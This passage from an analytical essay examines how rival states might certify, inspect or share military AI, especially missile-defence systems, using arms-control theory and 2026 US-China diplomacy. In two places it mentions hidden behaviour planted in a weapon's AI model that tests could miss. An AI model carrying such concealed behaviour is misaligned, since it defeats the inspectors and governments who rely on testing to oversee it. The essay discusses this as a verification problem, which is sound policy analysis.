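Trager and colleagues propose an international body for civilian AI that would certify countries rather than companies or their models. The International AI Organization (IAIO) would help set minimum standards and judge whether each country had suitable laws and enforced them. One possible standard would require companies to get a licence before training any model that needs more than 10²⁴ computing operations. National regulators would deal with the companies, so international inspectors would see fewer trade secrets.

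Members would put pressure on uncertified countries by refusing to import their products containing AI, and might also refuse to sell them advanced chips. A member that failed to impose these restrictions could lose its own certificate. International rules are often weak because each government hopes that others will punish violators. Under this plan, enforcement would happen by default, and a government that wanted to avoid it would have to persuade the others to change the rules. However, the arrangement could collapse if a few large markets left.

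The plan excludes military and intelligence systems. Trager and colleagues expect progress on arms control to be slow and think governments should regulate civilian AI first because private companies build most of the leading models. They hope that civilian monitoring will produce methods that governments can later use for weapons.

A military version would lack the plan's main penalty, since A does not expect to sell its missile defence to B. Inspectors would also struggle to find the rules they were meant to judge. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence because governments often do not publish their defence rules, and outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist. It is also unclear who would run the body. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial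 Intelligence Governance*, find that Washington and Beijing disagree over the role of the United Nations, and suggest direct talks on military AI instead.

Two rivals could still assess each other's testing offices. B could examine the office that tests A's weapons and ask whether it is independent of the engineers, whether it has ever stopped a system from entering service, and how it investigates accidents. B would then not have to inspect every new version of the software. But other countries accepted the 737 MAX in the same way, by trusting the FAA, which had trusted Boeing. B would therefore need to test some of A's systems itself to check whether the office's approval was reliable.

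### Updates, rare failures and weak standards

A certificate describes the software that inspectors saw, and A may replace that software a week later. Open Skies required 90 days' notice for a new camera, which would be far too long to wait to correct a dangerous fault. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) suggests basing certification on requirements that stay useful as AI changes, such as training for developers, and revising the technical requirements as needed.

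A's engineers could apply the same idea to the battery by separating the program that limits firing from the model that identifies objects. The limits would seldom change, so B could insist on a full inspection, perhaps with machine-checked proofs, whenever they did. A could update the model at any time if it repeated the agreed tests and sent B the results and the new fingerprint. For an urgent correction, A might install the update first and send the results within a few days. This arrangement would not work for a weapon that keeps learning in the field, because each change to its model would make the certificate out of date.

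Certification would not stop A from secretly changing the software just before an attack. It is meant to reduce accidents between states that want to avoid war, and B would still need its own warning system in case A did not want to avoid one.

Tests can also miss rare failures, just as a few wargames can. If a battery wrongly fires at a share *p* of harmless objects, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without a mistake is:

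(1 − p)ⁿ

A battery that fires at one harmless object in 1,000 would have a 74 per cent chance of passing 300 tests. With 3,000 tests, its chance would fall to 5 per cent. Inspectors could run that many in a simulator, but a simulator contains only what its designers thought of. Inspectors may also miss behaviour that someone has hidden in the battery's AI model.

Aviation regulators face the same problem and do not rely on tests alone. Airlines report faults, investigators publish the causes of accidents, and regulators order changes to every aircraft of the same type. Militaries could report faults too, but missile defences rarely fire outside exercises, so there would be much less experience to learn from. Limits on what the system can do help more, because they work even when the tests have missed something. If the battery can never fire more than two interceptors without a new order,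 B knows how large a mistake could be.

The remaining objection is that states will agree only on a standard that the least careful of them already meets. The Open Skies limits show how this can happen. Every member had to accept them, so they were modest even for 1992, and by 2017 anyone could buy a sharper picture from a satellite company. This did little harm, because even a blurred picture of a tank is useful. But a weak standard for missile defence could be worse than none if B trusted the certificate and took fewer precautions.

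Aviation avoids some of this by treating the international standard as a minimum. The FAA assesses foreign regulators itself, which gives airlines that want to fly to the United States a reason to be based in countries that pass. With only two rivals, the weaker one may face no such pressure.

Certificates could record measurements instead of just a pass, as the Open Skies inspectors did when they set a minimum height for each type of aircraft. Suppose A's battery fires at one harmless test object in 200, and B's at one in 2,000. Both would pass a lenient standard, and their certificates would look the same. If the certificates gave the figures, B would know that an unexplained launch from A was more likely to be a mistake, and A would know how its own battery looked to B.

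## What governments gain and lose by joining

Tests that show state B how often state A's missile defence fires at harmless objects could also show B which missiles the system fails to recognise, so A may have an honest reason to refuse the tests. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because an agreement needs enough openness to expose cheating, but too much openness helps the other side attack.

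### Two thresholds

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A can secretly build weapons and state B wants to stop it. B can take costly action, such as attacking A or building its own weapons, or it can offer A a better settlement of their disputes in return for restraint. A decides whether to allow monitoring. A could remove the fear of secret cheating, which many theorists blame for the lack of agreements, by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman set out to explain why states usually don't allow this.

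The first threshold is the least openness that would deter A from cheating. Leaving out a small discount for later gains, A keeps the deal if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds before B's next check, and *τ* is the chance that the check exposes a programme that has not yet succeeded. *G* is what A would gain from the new weapons, and *k* is the cost of trying to build them. *S* is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and is the most B can offer A as a reward. A loses the reward if B catches it, and also if the programme succeeds, because B then learns of the weapons.

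Suppose the programme has a 10 per cent chance of success, the weapons would be worth 65 to A, trying costs 1, and the deal saves 10. The right-hand side is then 5.5. If B's checks never exposed anything, cheating would lose A only 1 of the deal's savings on average, so A would cheat. To deter A, B needs a 50 per cent chance of exposing the programme. If the weapons were worth only 35, a 17 per cent chance would be enough.

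The second threshold is the most openness that A can safely allow. Inspectors who look for banned weapons also learn about A's bases and forces, which makes an attack by B more likely to succeed. Suppose everything in dispute is worth 100, and A could get 25 by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. A then needs at least 25 from the deal, which leaves at most 75 for B. If the inspectors have learned so much that attacking is worth 80 to B, no division of the 100 gives both states as much as they could get by breaking the deal.

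A deal is possible only if the chance of detection B needs is lower than the highest chance A can safely allow. Suppose B needs a 50 per cent chance of exposing a secret programme. If A can safely allow enough openness for a 70 per cent chance, they can settle on any level in between. If A can safely allow only 30 per cent, no inspection scheme will satisfy both.

Weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian products raise the first threshold, because inspectors must search more places and look more closely. The second threshold falls when the weapons share a site with other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare warships, which are large and easy to tell from civilian vessels, with cyber weapons, which are neither large nor easy to tell from civilian products. Military AI is more like cyber weapons, and much of it runs inside the command networks that governments guard most carefully.

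### How well the theory fits the record

Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because they might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to make sure Germany stayed weaker. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which they could monitor through espionage. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003.

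Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help. According to Coe and Vaynman, better monitoring of this kind made the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement possible in 1972. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles involved inspections, and the two governments reached it only after they came to see inspections as less dangerous than they had in an earlier round of talks.

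These cases are good evidence that governments worry about what inspectors will learn, but weaker evidence that other concerns matter little. The Joint Data Exchange Center would have cost little and filtered its data to protect secrets, yet the two governments never opened it. Governments may not carry out a deal even when their thresholds leave room for one.

Domestic politics may explain part of the difference. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), according to New Books Network's summary, argues that changes of leadership or unrest at home can make arms control possible. The 1998 promise to share launch data would fit, since both presidents were in a weak position at the time. If so, political uncertainty at home may help produce agreements that later leaders have little interest in keeping.

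The model also leaves out false alarms. In it, B sometimes misses cheating but never wrongly accuses A. That assumption suits a hidden weapons factory better than an automated defence system, whose accidents can look deliberate. If B checked every month, with a 1 per cent chance each time of mistaking a fault for a violation, an honest A would have a 45 per cent chance of being falsely accused at least once in five years. A and B would therefore need a way to explain faults as well as detect cheating, and the explanations might reveal still more about A's system.

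### Placing the five arrangements

Coe and Vaynman's reasoning also applies to automated defences, though they did not write about them. In these arrangements, cheating means hiding an attack, sending false data or secretly changing an agreed system. The table starts with the arrangement that has the widest gap between the thresholds.

| Arrangement | What a partner must see to detect cheating | What this could show an attacker | Room for a deal |
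|---|---|---|---|
| Signals at encounters | How ships and aircraft behave | Little that radar does not already show | Yes |
| Exchanging warning data | Filtered reports in calm times, raw data in a crisis | Gaps in satellite and radar coverage | In calm times |
| Certification | Tests of the real system, repeated after updates | Which objects the system misjudges | For limits on firing |
| Joint interception | Aiming data and the orders given to interceptors | How many missiles the shield could stop, and where | Perhaps against other countries |
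| Common AI | Training data, code and every update | Most of what the sensors and software can miss | Not with present methods |

Signals come first because a state can check them with its own sensors. Launch notices are nearly as easy to check, since satellites show afterwards whether a missile flew as announced.

For other warning data, whether an exchange can work depends on how tense relations are. On an ordinary day, B can use a filtered report because it has little reason to think that A is hiding anything. In a crisis, A would gain more by deceiving B, so B would need fuller data before it could believe a reassuring report. That data would also be more dangerous to share, because a government considering an attack could immediately exploit any blind spots it revealed. A crisis therefore raises the amount of data B needs and lowers the amount A can safely share, so an exchange that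 worked well a month earlier may no longer be possible.

How much a state reveals by having its system certified depends on what inspectors test. They can try to make A's battery fire a third interceptor without learning how its radar works. To certify that the battery recognises missiles, they would have to show it thousands of objects and record its mistakes, and that record would help anyone planning an attack. A could reveal only an overall error rate, but B would then have to trust the office that calculated it.

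If A and B intercepted missiles jointly, B would need data good enough to aim by and some assurance that the shield could not protect A from retaliation if A struck first. Those data would also show B where the shield was weakest. The danger is smaller if the shield covers only medium-range missiles from other countries, as the retired officers proposed for NATO and Russia in 2012. Even then, each partner would learn about radars it might one day have to evade.

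A common AI is the hardest case. B would want to check every update and all the training data for hidden behaviour, but the best data would come from secret sensors. Once each state had its own copy of the AI, it could also privately test millions of simulated missiles until it found a disguise that the AI missed. These weaknesses would not cancel out, because whichever state struck first could use them.

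Better methods of checking could widen the gap between the thresholds. Digital fingerprints would help most with certification, and secure computation with data exchange. If the governments shared a common AI, neither method would stop a partner from practising attacks on its own copy.

### Unequal gains and the fear of being cut off

Two states can both benefit from an exchange and still quarrel over who benefits more. Suppose state A's sensors miss 1 per cent of missile launches and state B's miss 30 per cent. If their errors are unrelated and they share all their sensor data, each will miss only 0.3 per cent. B's detection rate rises by almost 30 percentage points and A's by less than one.

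A may still gain a lot indirectly, because a better-informed B is less likely to launch by mistake. The United States offered Russia data in the late 1990s for this reason. But it is hard to show a legislature that sharing data prevented a war, and easy for legislators to see the loss of secrecy. The stronger side usually has more useful data to give, and those data also reveal more about its most advanced equipment.

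The weaker side may be just as reluctant. Russia had the most to gain from the temporary centre in Colorado, but it withheld its own electronic data to hide its system's limits. China has a similar problem, since its nuclear arsenal is much smaller than the American one. If shared information helped the United States find a few dozen more of a country's missiles, it would matter much more to China than to Russia.

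In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state compensates the other for its restraint by giving way in other disputes. The United States could offer China access to advanced AI chips, but *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two governments kept chip export controls out of their September talks. The US Commerce Department tightened those controls again three days before Trump and Xi met in November, according to AsiaOne. After the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that thinks this way will see a common AI as a concession to its rival, even if it trusts the rival not to sabotage the model.

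Dependence is another disadvantage. If B closes its own radars because A's data are better, A can threaten to stop the data whenever they quarrel. Even friendly governments do this. The United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025 while pressing it to negotiate with Russia.

Suppose closing its radars would save B $1 billion a year, and B sees a 5 per cent chance each year that A will cut off the data in a crisis. Closing them is worthwhile only if B thinks losing the data would do less than $20 billion of harm, and few governments would put the harm of having no warning during a possible nuclear attack that low. B will therefore probably keep its own radars. This protects B if A cuts off the data, but it also means the exchange saves no money and either government can easily drop it.

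### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

American and Chinese leaders have so far chosen promises and talks that require almost no openness. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had to admit inspectors or describe its command system.

Neither government can check the other's promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this may not matter much if neither wants to break it. Leaders have little reason to give a computer the power to start a nuclear war. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the gain from cheating is so small that a deal can survive with hardly any monitoring. The promise offers less protection against false alarms, because a president who keeps control of the decision may still rely on a mistaken AI assessment.

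Donald Trump agreed with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The first talks under Trump were due in September, before Xi's visit to the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported in September that teams from both countries had discussed AI during trade consultations. On 20 September, Bessent proposed the system for alerting each other to AI incidents, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept.

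It had accepted by the end of Xi's visit five days later. The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes almost identical passages from the fact sheet and the Chinese government's statement. Both promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The main difference is that the American text refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

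In a speech on 10 November, reported in ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is a small step towards certification, since each government would learn how the other thinks models should be tested but would not see any results or test a foreign military system.

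Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi had called for closer coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Xi was calling for action on AI in general, while Bessent described an agreement about military decisions.

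Bessent's wording would leave much of the danger in place. A's decision to fire two interceptors at a falling rocket stage might not count as a major military action, but it could alarm B. It is also unclear whether being "involved" means approving each shot or switching on the battery in the morning. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

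The incident channel could do more, even though it requires little openness. It addresses false accusations, which Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out, because A could report a fault before B treated it as an attack. A would have to reveal something about the fault, but only after an accident and only as much as it chose. But B would have little to check the report against. If the two governments later want verifiable reports, they could start with sealed records like those A's battery might keep, and open only the one for the day of the accident.

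The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at a summit in Miami. They have not publicly taken up the fuller set of red lines that American and Chinese experts proposed in September.

### Votes and summits

Larger diplomatic meetings have produced more detailed texts, but without the support of the countries that matter most. In November 2025, the disarmament committee of the United Nations General Assembly backed a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5. It urged governments to finish the elements of a possible agreement, with a view to future negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had supported a similar resolution in 2023. Both countries also opposed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, which the committee approved by a smaller majority.

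Russia officially holds that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. It prefers to discuss them in a group of experts in Geneva that works by consensus, where it can block any text it dislikes. The American objection is broader. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. That position would rule out a common AI under a world organisation, but not a direct agreement with Beijing.

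Governments have also discussed military AI at a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both endorsed a general call to action at the first, in The Hague in 2023. The United States supported a more detailed document in Seoul the following year, but China did not. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its final text, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

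Fear of revealing secrets doesn't explain this refusal very well, because a government could have signed the Spanish text without showing a rival anything. The text was not binding, and it asked governments to share information about their oversight of military AI only where consistent with national security. Its other principles included human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing.

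Competition is a more likely explanation. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government wants responsible limits but fears that its rivals will gain an advantage by ignoring them. A text without monitoring offers no protection against rivals who ignore the limits. The United States may also find it easier to make promises directly to China, since each can then demand something in return and stop keeping its promises if the other side stops.

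China supports human control in principle, and Xi joined Biden in affirming it for the decision to use nuclear weapons. But China's official definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon is so narrow that few real weapons would meet it. Beijing can therefore endorse a ban on such weapons without giving up much. Russia objects to rules on military AI but still exchanges launch notices with the United States.

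### Why allies can share more

Openness is much less dangerous between allies, because neither expects the other to attack. On 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, France announced that Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden had declared their intention to join it in founding an international centre for AI in defence (ICAID). The centre will be in Rennes, France, and should be fully operational during 2027, according to onvista's *Fünf EU-Länder planen Zentrum für KI in der Verteidigung* (2026). It is meant to speed up the use of AI in support of military operations.

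The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026) reports that the members plan to share best practices, anticipate advances in AI and develop practical solutions. They do not need inspectors to check that a partner isn't preparing to attack them. A German engineer who learns about a weakness in French software is more likely to help fix it than to exploit it.

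Membership is open to other "like-minded" states, presumably not Russia or China. The centre could even make cooperation with them harder. If it helps European forces use AI faster, Russian planners may feel they have to respond. France's partners may also become less willing to discuss their shared methods with Moscow, because each would also reveal the others' secrets.

Allies do not automatically agree either. In October, La Lettre's *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (2026) described French plans, which had met early American resistance, for a NATO centre in Rennes that is also due to open in 2027. Britain supported that plan but was not one of the five countries that announced ICAID. A centre for research and best practices also would not settle who may authorise an allied weapon to fire.

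The United States and Canada have run NORAD together since 1958. Their officers share a command and data on incoming missiles, which is much more than the United States and Russia planned for the Joint Data Exchange Center. Even so, Canada declined in 2005 to join the American missile defence programme. Canadian officers continued to help detect missiles, but the United States alone decided whether to shoot them down.
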